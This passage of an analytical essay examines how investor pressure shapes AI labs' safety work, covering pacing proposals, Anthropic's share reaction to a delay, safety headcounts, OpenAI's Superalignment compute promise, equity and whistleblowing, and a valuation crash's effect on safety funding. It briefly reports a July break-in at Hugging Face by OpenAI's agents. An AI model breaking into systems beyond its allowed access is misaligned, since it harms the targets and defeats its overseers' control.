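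Labs may also be unable to make the agreement they say they need. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that American antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, because it generally treats an agreement among competitors to hold back products as a way to limit supply and raise prices. Amodei likewise wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support. Anthropic committed unilaterally to only one of the essay's three steps, admitting embedded evaluators. Amodei also made clear that "pacing" didn't mean halting training.

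A slowdown across all labs commercially benefits whichever one is ahead, because it can keep its lead without speeding up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its IPO when Amodei called for a slowdown. But Altman and Musk, whose companies were trying to catch up, responded favorably. Their support makes it less likely that the proposal was only a way to protect Anthropic's lead, though public agreement doesn't commit a rival to anything until there are binding rules.

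In the November essay, Amodei proposed that all labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to balancing safety against pressure from investors to release models. This is among the most direct claims that investors affect the pace of a lab's work, but it is the news agency's interpretation. Fear of falling behind OpenAI would explain the short wait just as well.

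The 14-day rule also has little effect on what investors earn in the short run, because Anthropic can sell the new model during those two weeks. It only promises not to use the model for research that would make future models more capable.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer plainly inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude after AI starts improving itself in earnest. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and only the longer wait, which he wants for the whole industry, would add about that much time. Even that wait may delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with older models.

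Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland concludes that reducing the risk that far would probably require an international agreement.

On the day of Anthropic's IPO, Amodei compared earlier AI development to driving at 60 miles an hour and said that Anthropic could now drive at 200 but might choose 90, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. That would still be 50% faster than before. METR's estimate that the pace doubled corresponds to 120 on the same scale, but it covers the period before Anthropic postponed its pre-training.

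Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead many times to act on its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

### How investors responded to a delay

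Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a slowdown on 30 November. Lotz reported the essay about twenty minutes before the market opened, and the shares opened roughly 7% higher. They closed up 15.86% at $106.45, their highest close since the IPO, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). The company's value rose by $190 billion to $1.42 trillion.

The delay can't easily explain a rise that large. If investors thought Anthropic had a 20% chance of being ruined by a disaster, the extra safety work would have to cut that chance to about 7% to make the company 15.86% more valuable, even if the six weeks cost nothing. Few people would expect so much from six weeks of preparation for a single model.

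Some buyers were probably looking for a bargain, since the shares had fallen to just under their $83 offer price the week before. The recovery had also begun before the essay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) records a large gain on the previous trading day, when nobody had announced a delay. Six earlier days of trading are also too few to judge how large a normal move in the shares would be.

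That Monday Reuters also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Rumors of an encryption breakthrough had circulated over the weekend. Some experts thought them overblown, but shares in several cybersecurity companies rose by 8% to 12%. Investors may have bought Anthropic because its models seemed more powerful than they had thought. The delay could even have strengthened that impression, since a lab that needs better protection against theft presumably has valuable models.

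The wider market contributed less. The Nasdaq rose 1.45% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Alphabet rose 7.4%, and its stake in Anthropic gained about $25 billion, but Alphabet is worth trillions, so that gain can't explain most of its rise.

Investors could also have liked the delay for purely financial reasons. Anthropic was short of chips, and it could use those that weren't training the next model to serve customers. It spent $9.7 billion on compute for developing models in the first half of 2026, or about $2.2 billion every six weeks. One pre-training run accounts for only part of that, but Anthropic could earn revenue from some of the chips freed by the delay.

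Still, if most investors had believed that losing six weeks would cost Anthropic the race to AGI, the shares would probably not have opened higher within half an hour of the news. Either they didn't think the race was that close, or they expected Anthropic to keep its lead anyway. The rise also makes it easier for Amodei to delay again, because no shareholder can point to a loss.

The September call is harder to judge because it changed no release date and AI shares fell that autumn for other reasons. Anthropic still sold its shares above the planned range two months later. On the day of the IPO, Amodei repeated that business and political pressure wouldn't set the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). Buyers therefore knew that the company might choose to go slower, but also that it was spending heavily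 to stay ahead and that its largest proposals depended on other labs.

A slowdown of the whole industry would put more money at stake. Axios reported in July that about 40% of the stock market was tied to AI. Investors who are unconcerned by a six-week delay at one lab might react very differently to a law that slowed every lab for a year.

### What the Hugging Face break-in cost

The July break-in by OpenAI's agents tested the opposite case, a lab with too little safety. OpenAI is private, and the thinly traded futures linked to its value are a poor guide to how much value investors thought the company had lost. A new funding round would be a better measure, because investors would have to agree on a price that others could compare with OpenAI's $852 billion valuation from March 2026.

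The direct damage was small. Amodei wrote in September that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. For an investor who thinks only about OpenAI's next few quarters, the main harm was probably the interrupted training.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Two days later Anthropic priced its IPO above the planned range, so the IPO's buyers don't seem to have seen the suit as a threat to every lab. They may even have thought it would help Anthropic by hurting a rival.

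Whether the threat of a lawsuit makes a lab test for longer depends on how much the lab expects to pay. Suppose OpenAI saw a 50% chance of having to pay $1 billion, and a new model would bring in $1 billion a month. Avoiding the suit would be worth $500 million, or about two weeks of sales, so the threat would justify only about two more weeks of testing, even if that testing were certain to prevent another attack. A court order requiring particular safeguards before each release could delay models for much longer.

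## Whether investor pressure shows in safety staffing and budgets

A lab under pressure from investors could cut safety staff and compute without changing its release dates. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because no leading lab regularly publishes how many people work on safety or how much compute they use. The evidence is limited to rough counts, a promise that OpenAI reportedly didn't keep, and the accounts of people who resigned or lost their jobs.

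### Why safety spending is hard to count

Some safety work also makes a model easier to sell. Researchers worried about AI safety did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer, and OpenAI then used it to make ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until February 2026, worked both on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users, and on defenses against using AI to make biological weapons, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Mrinank Sharma Resigns After Public ‘World In Peril’ Warning*. Reducing flattery probably improves the product, while a filter that blocks questions about pathogens mostly protects people other than the customer and sometimes frustrates biologists who pay for the model. A lab can count both as safety, so its total safety spending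 could rise while it spent less on preventing rare catastrophes.

The answer also depends on which jobs count as safety work. Suppose a lab with 5,000 staff has 100 people working on alignment, 50 testing models for dangerous abilities, 150 dealing with abuse by users and 200 protecting its systems from theft. Its safety share is 2% if only alignment counts, and rises to 3%, 6% and 10% as each of the other groups is added in turn.

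Even the total number of staff can be uncertain. In August 2026, Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees. Three months later, Nolan (2026) reported more than 5,000 in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The company probably didn't double in size that quickly, so a safety share calculated from the wrong figure could be off by a factor of two.

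### The best available figures

The most quoted estimate comes from a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, in which Olson (2026) suggested that all the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarizes the numbers behind this estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, has studied the labs' job openings, which indicate whom they want to hire next.

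| What the figure covers | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI | About 373 of more than 11,000 (3.4%) | March 2026 |
| Safety staff at OpenAI alone | About 200 | March 2026 |
| Safety staff at xAI alone | Two or three | March 2026 |
| Sales and related jobs among Anthropic's openings | From 17% to 31% | Over one year |
| Sales and related jobs among OpenAI's openings | From 18% to 28% | Over one year |
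| Anthropic's spending on compute to develop models | $9.7 billion, safety share unpublished | First half of 2026 |
| OpenAI's planned spending on compute | About $50 billion, safety share unpublished | 2026 |

If the figures for OpenAI and xAI come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had only about 170 safety staff between them. That seems low for Anthropic, and Mentat notes that Olson's definition of a safety job is unclear. I would trust the estimate for little more than showing that safety staff are a small minority.

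The share of staff working on safety can also fall while the safety team grows. OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its staff in 2026. If a lab grows from 4,000 people to 8,000 and its safety staff grow from 200 to 300, the share drops from 5% to 3.75%. Whether the lab has become less careful depends on how much the work that needs checking has grown.

Investors who want fast growth would welcome the rise in sales hiring, but any software company hires more salespeople when businesses start buying its product. Epoch's category includes technical staff who help customers install AI, which may be why Fore's count of about 90 sales openings among more than 500 at Anthropic gives a much smaller share.

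Public figures on compute cover total spending but not the portion used for safety. One percent of what Anthropic spent on developing models in the first half of 2026 would be $97 million. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that the company's compute spending is quadrupling every year. At that rate, if a safety team kept the same number of chips, its share would fall by three-quarters in a year without anybody deciding to cut it.

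Published research is easier to count but may mislead more. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a Google model to classify publications by their titles, covering 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, all up to 2025. The safety share fell markedly over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI, though the labs' uncertainty ranges mostly overlapped. But Anthropic puts much of its alignment research on a separate site that the count seems to have missed. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its chatbots, which lowers its safety share. Labs also keep secret most of their work on making leading models more capable, so including unpublished work would mostly lower the safety share.

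### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to a new team called Superalignment, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured to date, spread over four years. The promise was much smaller than it sounded because it excluded compute secured later. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by that July, it owed the team 20 units, or an average of five a year. If the company then used 1,000 units in 2026, the promise would cover 0.5% of that year's compute.

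Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month, just after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members, and Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work.

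In August 2024 Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. If that means current compute, it is far larger than the original commitment. It would come to about $10 billion in 2026, based on Epoch AI's figure of about $50 billion for that year. But it is easier to meet, because any team's work can count, including work that mainly improves the product. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would let anyone check whether it is meeting the commitment.

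Other safety staff left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, told Fortune that the number of people working on long-term AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Those figures can't be compared with the 200 counted in 2026, which surely covers a much broader set of jobs. OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and disbanded a small team called Mission Alignment in February 2026. In each case at least some members moved to other teams and may have continued the same work. But a separate team has a leader who can complain publicly if it doesn't receive its chips, as Leike did.

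Product competition explains the Superalignment episode better than investor pressure does. Serving ChatGPT's users took the same scarce chips the team needed, and Leike blamed OpenAI's focus on products. Sutskever had also voted to fire Altman six months earlier, which was reason enough for him to leave. Investors also cared about those products, since OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that October on the strength of their growth. But nobody has reported that an investor asked OpenAI to give the team less compute.

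### How shares make it expensive to leave

The shares labs give their staff usually vest, meaning employees come to own them in installments and lose any unvested shares if they leave. Many companies also have a "cliff," a date before which nothing vests.

Suppose a safety researcher receives shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years, and the price quadruples in the first 18 months. The researcher now owns $6 million of shares and has another $10 million still to vest. Resigning would forfeit that $10 million. Objecting in public would cost much less if the researcher kept the job. Even if the criticism cut the share price by 5%, which few employees could cause, the loss would be $800,000. A one-in-ten chance of being fired for it would add $1 million to the expected cost.

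Investors' beliefs about AGI affect this calculation through the share price. If the shares had stayed flat, resigning would have cost the researcher $2.5 million. Optimistic investors quadrupled that cost without contacting the researcher or mentioning safety. The example's price rise is plausible, since Anthropic's valuation grew fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026, though new money accounted for some of that growth.

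Employees of a private company can't easily sell even vested shares. They depend on tender offers, in which the company arranges for investors to buy staff shares at a set price and decides when the sale happens and who may take part. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million of shares in one offer and former employees only $2 million. OpenAI then said it would treat both groups alike. Until it did, a researcher who left would have had to wait longer to sell their shares, and would have had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

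In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement clauses, which are promises not to criticize a former employer, and that those who refused could lose vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologized. OpenAI said it would not cancel vested shares and released former employees from their clauses unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. That summer Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained such clauses and said it would not enforce them.

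The OpenAI contracts are the clearest evidence that a lab has used equity to discourage criticism, because the terms were in writing. They don't show that investors wanted those terms, since a company has many reasons of its own to avoid bad publicity.

### What wealth makes possible

Money can also free people to speak. A researcher who has sold $6 million of shares can live without a salary for years or fund safety research elsewhere. *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees* (The News International, 2026) reports that, according to financial advisers, clients at the labs worry about having so much wealth in one company. Many who still hold shares reduce their exposure with variable prepaid forwards, which pay cash now in return for shares later, and one adviser said a large group plan to sell when the price reaches certain levels. Employees who have hedged lose less if bad news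 hurts the company. But unvested shares are much harder to protect, and anyone waiting for a target price would rather the bad news came after the sale.

Anthropic seems to see the risk. Fore writes that the company reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted to being unhappy at the idea, as most people probably would be. The question can't do much to screen out others who feel the same way, since anyone who has prepared for the interview will know what to say.

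Scarce researchers also have power because labs can't replace them quickly. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, with favorable vesting schedules, for the most sought-after. Employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation toward supporting some of it, including an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticized. The researchers may not deserve all the credit, because executives were also facing a public backlash, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's observations of its own technology ultimately drive its policy positions.

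One of OpenAI's investors told Curi that chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep the best researchers. This is one of the few recorded cases of an investor in a lab talking about safety staff. An investor who expects AGI soon should care a great deal about losing the people who can build it. If those people threaten to leave over safety, the investor has a reason to support it too. The same concern would give investors a reason to favor less testing at a lab whose best researchers were impatient with it.

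### Two resignations at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, whose September 2026 resignation the New York comptroller later cited, worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). The departure therefore did not reduce Anthropic's safety research staff. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, said both cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

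Coxon's equity makes his case unusual. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a rival, which could suggest a financial motive, but a campaign to slow every lab would hardly raise their value.

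Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried about what would happen next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The pressure he described came from competition with OpenAI and China, and he thought some colleagues feared both too much. Nothing he told Mills shows that shareholders had changed a decision.

Several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns without leaving. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger presumably had far more shares at stake than Coxon, who had been there for four months. So owning many shares doesn't always keep employees silent, at least at a company that has told its staff and investors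 that it takes extinction seriously.

Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter appeared on 9 February 2026, three days before Anthropic announced its $30 billion round and about two weeks before it dropped its promise to pause. Sharma wrote that it was hard to let stated values govern actions in fast-moving organizations. The timing looks suspicious, but people often leave fast-growing companies, and according to Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'*, two other researchers had left Anthropic the week before to pursue new ventures. The letter may describe the funding round's effect on Anthropic, or just what it is like to work at a company growing that quickly.

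### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company alleged that they had mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that a week later the researchers denied the allegation in a published letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies.

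*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports two accounts that agree on little beyond the dismissals.

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | An investigation found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information | Balesni believes they put safety before the company's near-term interests |
| Contact with outsiders | No details given | Korbak was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and says talking to METR was his job |
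| Handling of documents | A "breach of trust" | Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material |
| Effect on others | The decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out | Former colleagues are now afraid to speak |

METR had been investigating the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation and published a detailed report in late August. Balesni worked on commitments across companies to ensure that AI models can be monitored. Both jobs involve telling outsiders things a company might prefer to keep private, so a strict confidentiality rule will affect safety researchers more often than, say, chip designers. OpenAI may have enforced a real rule, but the effect on safety work could still be what the researchers fear.

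*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes an internal memo and OpenAI's public statement. To judge the firings, outsiders would need the policy, the messages that allegedly broke it, and records of how OpenAI has treated similar leaks unrelated to safety. If the company had only warned salespeople for the same thing, the researchers' account would look much stronger.

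OpenAI was still preparing to list its shares, though not in 2026, and a frank account of the break-in could have worried buyers, which gave the company a motive to withhold one. But even without outside investors, it would have had a motive to keep its secrets from competitors. In November OpenAI also let METR in as an embedded evaluator, as the researchers' letter had urged. This suggests OpenAI did not simply want to keep METR out, although it has more control over what an embedded evaluator looks at than over what employees tell an evaluator.

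### Anthropic after the listing

In Nolan's article on Anthropic, three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Later employees joined a company heading for one of the largest stock market listings in history.

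Staff who join mainly for the shares could affect control of Anthropic as well as its culture. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's trust, the employees' views are one of the company's safeguards, and such staff would weaken it.

Anthropic has also lost outside allies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the lab most likely to get everyone killed. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human help, work that Anthropic could pursue just as hard if it were private. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic still aims to show that a lab can build AI carefully and succeed commercially.

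Nolan's sources blame growth more than the public listing. The article appeared only nine days after the first trade, so they could have seen little of what public shareholders would do.

### The people who say nothing

Suppose a lab has 200 safety researchers and five criticize it in public. An outsider can't tell from this whether ten of them think the lab is reckless and half spoke up, or 100 think so and company shares, friendships or fear of dismissal keep 95 quiet. Reporters also look for people with complaints, and few contented employees say so publicly, so a handful of resignations can make a lab look more troubled than it is.

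Kokotajlo's contract proved that OpenAI had tied shares to silence, and Hubinger's reply proved that a senior employee could agree with a critic and keep working. But individual cases like these can't show how often either happens.

In June 2024, just after OpenAI released its former staff from their promises not to disparage the company, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Two years later, more than 1,100 lab employees signed an open letter on pacing AI, which OpenAI endorsed, so signing it carried little risk. The contrast suggests that the risk of speaking out depends a great deal on whether management objects.

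A better test would use vesting dates and share sales, because their timing doesn't depend on safety concerns at the lab. If employees stay quiet to protect their shares, resignations and public criticism should cluster just after these dates. Anthropic may soon provide an example. Companies usually bar staff from selling shares for about six months after a listing, and if that limit applies at Anthropic, many employees will be able to sell freely for the first time around May 2027.

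## What a fall in AI valuations would do to safety research

By May 2027, Anthropic's shares may be worth much more or much less than at its listing. The price will also matter to safety researchers outside the company, because founders, employees and foundations have promised a large part of the labs' shares to charity. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. A deeper fall would reduce funding for some safety work, make other safety work cheaper and change how hard the labs race. The net effect on safety research would depend mostly on why investors sold.

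### The fall of autumn 2026

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite reached a record on 6 October. On 5 November it fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below the record (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). It still hadn't recovered on 4 December, when it closed at 24,187 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*, 2026).

The midterm elections on 3 November set off the worst day of the selloff. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters backed candidates and ballot measures that aimed to limit data centers (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Dan Ives, a usually optimistic analyst, now expected the growth of the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027 rather than in 2028 or 2029, though he still thought the biggest companies would spend more than $1 trillion that year.

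Investors were already nervous about debt. US interest rates rose late in the summer, which hurt the "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that build data centers and rent out the computing power. By 5 November both had lost at least half their value in a month, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The table shows how far some shares had fallen during that day's trading.

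| Company | Main business | Fall during 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Chips | 15% |
| Nebius | Renting out computing power | 15% |
| CoreWeave | Renting out computing power | 12% |
| Nvidia | Chips | 9% |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | 6% |
| Amazon | Online shopping and cloud computing | 2.5% |
| Alphabet | Search, cloud computing and AI | 2% |

Two weeks later Anthropic completed the largest IPO on record. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, although worries about AI pushed the main US indexes to seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

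### Whether investors changed their minds about AGI

The heaviest losses fell on companies that depend on building data centers with borrowed money, and the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record. AI shares had been swinging for months because of worries about borrowing costs, according to Seattle DJC's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks* (2026). If investors had decided that AGI was much further away, Anthropic should have struggled to sell its shares. None of the three market professionals Reuters quoted mentioned AGI. One, Ted Parkhill of Incline Investment Management, said that AI would transform the world in the long run but that some AI shares cost too much.

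Higher interest rates can explain a large fall without any change in beliefs about AGI. Take the lab from the earlier example, with an ordinary business worth $600 billion and a 20% chance of being worth $10 trillion in ten years. Investors who want a 15% annual return would pay about $970 billion for it. If they start to want 20%, they would pay about $800 billion, which is 18% less, even though they still expect AGI on the same date with the same probability.

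The two explanations overlap, because labs need data centers to make progress. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the capacity that American data centers expect to add in 2028. Suppose the industry has 100 units of capacity and plans to add 50 that year. Losing 30% of the addition would leave it with 135 units instead of 150, and at 50% growth a year it would need about three more months to reach 150. An investor who thinks AGI depends mainly on computing power should therefore expect it about three months later, which is too short a delay to explain the fall in chip makers' shares.

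### Compute and the race

A crash would reach safety work through the labs' budgets, the price of compute, donors' wealth and the intensity of the race.

| What changes | Likely effect on risk |
|---|---|
| Labs that depend on new investment run short of money | Raises it |
| Customers leave and chips sit idle | Lowers it if safety researchers get the chips |
| Limits on construction make chips scarcer | Raises it if labs ration safety teams first, lowers it by slowing progress |
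| Donors' shares lose value | Raises it |
| Investors stop funding new labs | Probably lowers it |
| A lab loses its business but can still win the race | Raises it |

A fall in AI valuations could make compute cheaper or more expensive, depending on its cause. If AI companies lose customers, the data centers will still be there, and their owners will rent out chips for almost anything above the cost of running them. Researchers outside the labs could then run larger experiments on the same grant, but researchers trying to make models more capable could rent the cheap chips too. If limits on construction caused the fall, compute would become more expensive, and safety teams inside labs would have to compete harder with paying customers for chips.

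Two readers of *Finance and AI Timelines* disputed its prediction that pressure for profits would slow the race to AGI. One argued that Google's recent move into the lead showed that AGI research can prosper inside a profitable company. On that view, a crash might end the labs that depend on venture capital, but the race would continue within a few technology giants or with government money. The other doubted that OpenAI's investors were willing to make Altman stop racing, since he had already outlasted the board that fired him.

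Fewer labs should mean a safer race in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A crash would also change the incentives of the surviving labs. In the earlier testing example, a $100 billion lab gained $2 billion from a month of testing and lost $1 billion through delay. An 80% fall in its valuation would cut the gain to $400 million. If the prize also fell by 80%, because investors thought AGI would be worth less, the delay would cost $200 million and the lab would still test. If the prize stayed at $100 billion, the delay would still cost $1 billion and the lab would stop testing. So a lab whose sales collapse while AGI still looks close has the most reason to take risks.

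### A lab after an 80% fall

A fall in a lab's share price doesn't reduce its cash. If Anthropic's shares dropped 80% from their offer price, to $16.60, the company would still have the roughly $249 billion it held after its listing. It would run into trouble if its revenue also fell, because its commitments are fixed.

| Anthropic, October 2026 to the end of 2030 | Only the shares fall 80% | Revenue also falls 80% |
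|---|---|---|
| Cash | $249 billion | $249 billion |
| Revenue | $288 billion | $58 billion |
| Commitments due | $452 billion | $452 billion |
| Left for salaries and everything else | $85 billion | Minus $145 billion |

If Anthropic also spent $20 billion a year on salaries and other costs, and its commitments after September 2027 came due evenly, its cash would run out in early 2029 with the lower revenue. It would have more than two years to cut costs, renegotiate with suppliers or raise money.

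Raising money at the lower price would heavily dilute existing shareholders. To raise $100 billion at $83 a share, Anthropic would have to issue 1.2 billion shares, or 9% more than now exist. At $16.60 it would have to issue 6 billion, or 45% more. Google and Amazon, which are owed much of the money and own over a quarter of the company, might prefer waiting for payment to bankrupting it. In return, they could ask for concessions such as influence over product plans, and they would have far more leverage to get them than they do today.

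A private lab that needs new money every two years could feel the effects much sooner. To raise $40 billion, it would have to sell about 4.5% of the company at a pre-money valuation of $850 billion, and about 19% at $170 billion.

Firing safety researchers would save a lab little. If 200 of them cost $1 million each a year, a lab with Anthropic's commitments would save $200 million a year, about what it owes its suppliers for one day. It might still cut them, since companies in trouble often make similar cuts to every team. The larger danger is that the lab would need every new model to earn revenue immediately, and would shorten testing to release it sooner.

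### Donations that rest on AI shares

Much safety research outside the labs depends on a small number of donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a funder started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Berger (2026) in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, more than 50% above 2024. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and that they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total.

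Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects far more. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's listings could add about $40 billion a year in new giving to all causes, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He was using a model from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), which assumes that donors give away 10% of their assets each year. Anthropic has since listed, but OpenAI now plans to list in 2027.

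Berger said in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that the figure depends on the valuations of two potentially volatile companies, so the total could turn out much higher or lower. The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich added that in earlier booms even wealthy people gave away only 1% to 1.5% a year. Many new donors will use donor-advised funds, which give them the tax deduction immediately and let them choose the charities later. But Reich thought people who expect AGI within ten years might spend faster, since charity could have less to do afterwards.

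The promised money is almost entirely in the labs' own shares. The seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund.

| | At recent prices | After an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|
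| OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI | $220 billion | $44 billion |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | $22 billion |
| Anthropic's planned fund | About $75 billion | $15 billion |
| Total | $407 billion | $81 billion |
| Yearly giving at 10% | $41 billion | $8 billion |
| Yearly giving at 1.5% | $6 billion | $1.2 billion |

Estimates of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI differ. The Axios article *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) puts it at about $130 billion, which matches a $500 billion valuation of OpenAI rather than the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion.

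If a tenth of the surviving $8 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $800 million a year, probably at least as much as it was receiving from all donors in early 2026. A crash would therefore mostly cancel growth that hasn't happened yet. It would do the most damage to organizations that had already hired people in anticipation of that growth.

Gifts from Anthropic's staff are especially exposed to a fall in valuations before the spring of 2027, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until then. The company also matches employees' gifts with its own shares. An early employee who gives shares worth $1 million might direct $4 million to charity after a three-to-one match, but only $800,000 if the shares fall 80% before the charity sells them.

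Donors can protect their giving from a fall in AI valuations by selling stock beforehand. If the 40% of the stock market tied to AI fell by 80% and the rest held steady, a fund that tracks the whole market would lose about 32%. A foundation with $10 billion in that fund that gives away a tenth of its assets each year would then give about $680 million instead of $1 billion.

| Where the foundation keeps its $10 billion | Left after the crash | Next year's giving |
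|---|---|---|
| One lab's shares | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Half in the lab, half in a fund that tracks the market | $4.4 billion | $440 million |
| A fund that tracks the market | $6.8 billion | $680 million |
| Short-term government bonds | $10 billion | $1 billion |

Moving out of a lab's shares doesn't help much if the money goes into other AI companies. The News International reported in August that some wealth advisers' clients were moving into Nebius and CoreWeave, whose shares lost half their value by November.

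Some donors have a reason to keep their shares in AI labs. If AI advances quickly, the shares will probably rise, so donors will have the most money when safety work is most urgent. Economists call this mission hedging. It doesn't protect safety funding if valuations crash while the dangers remain.

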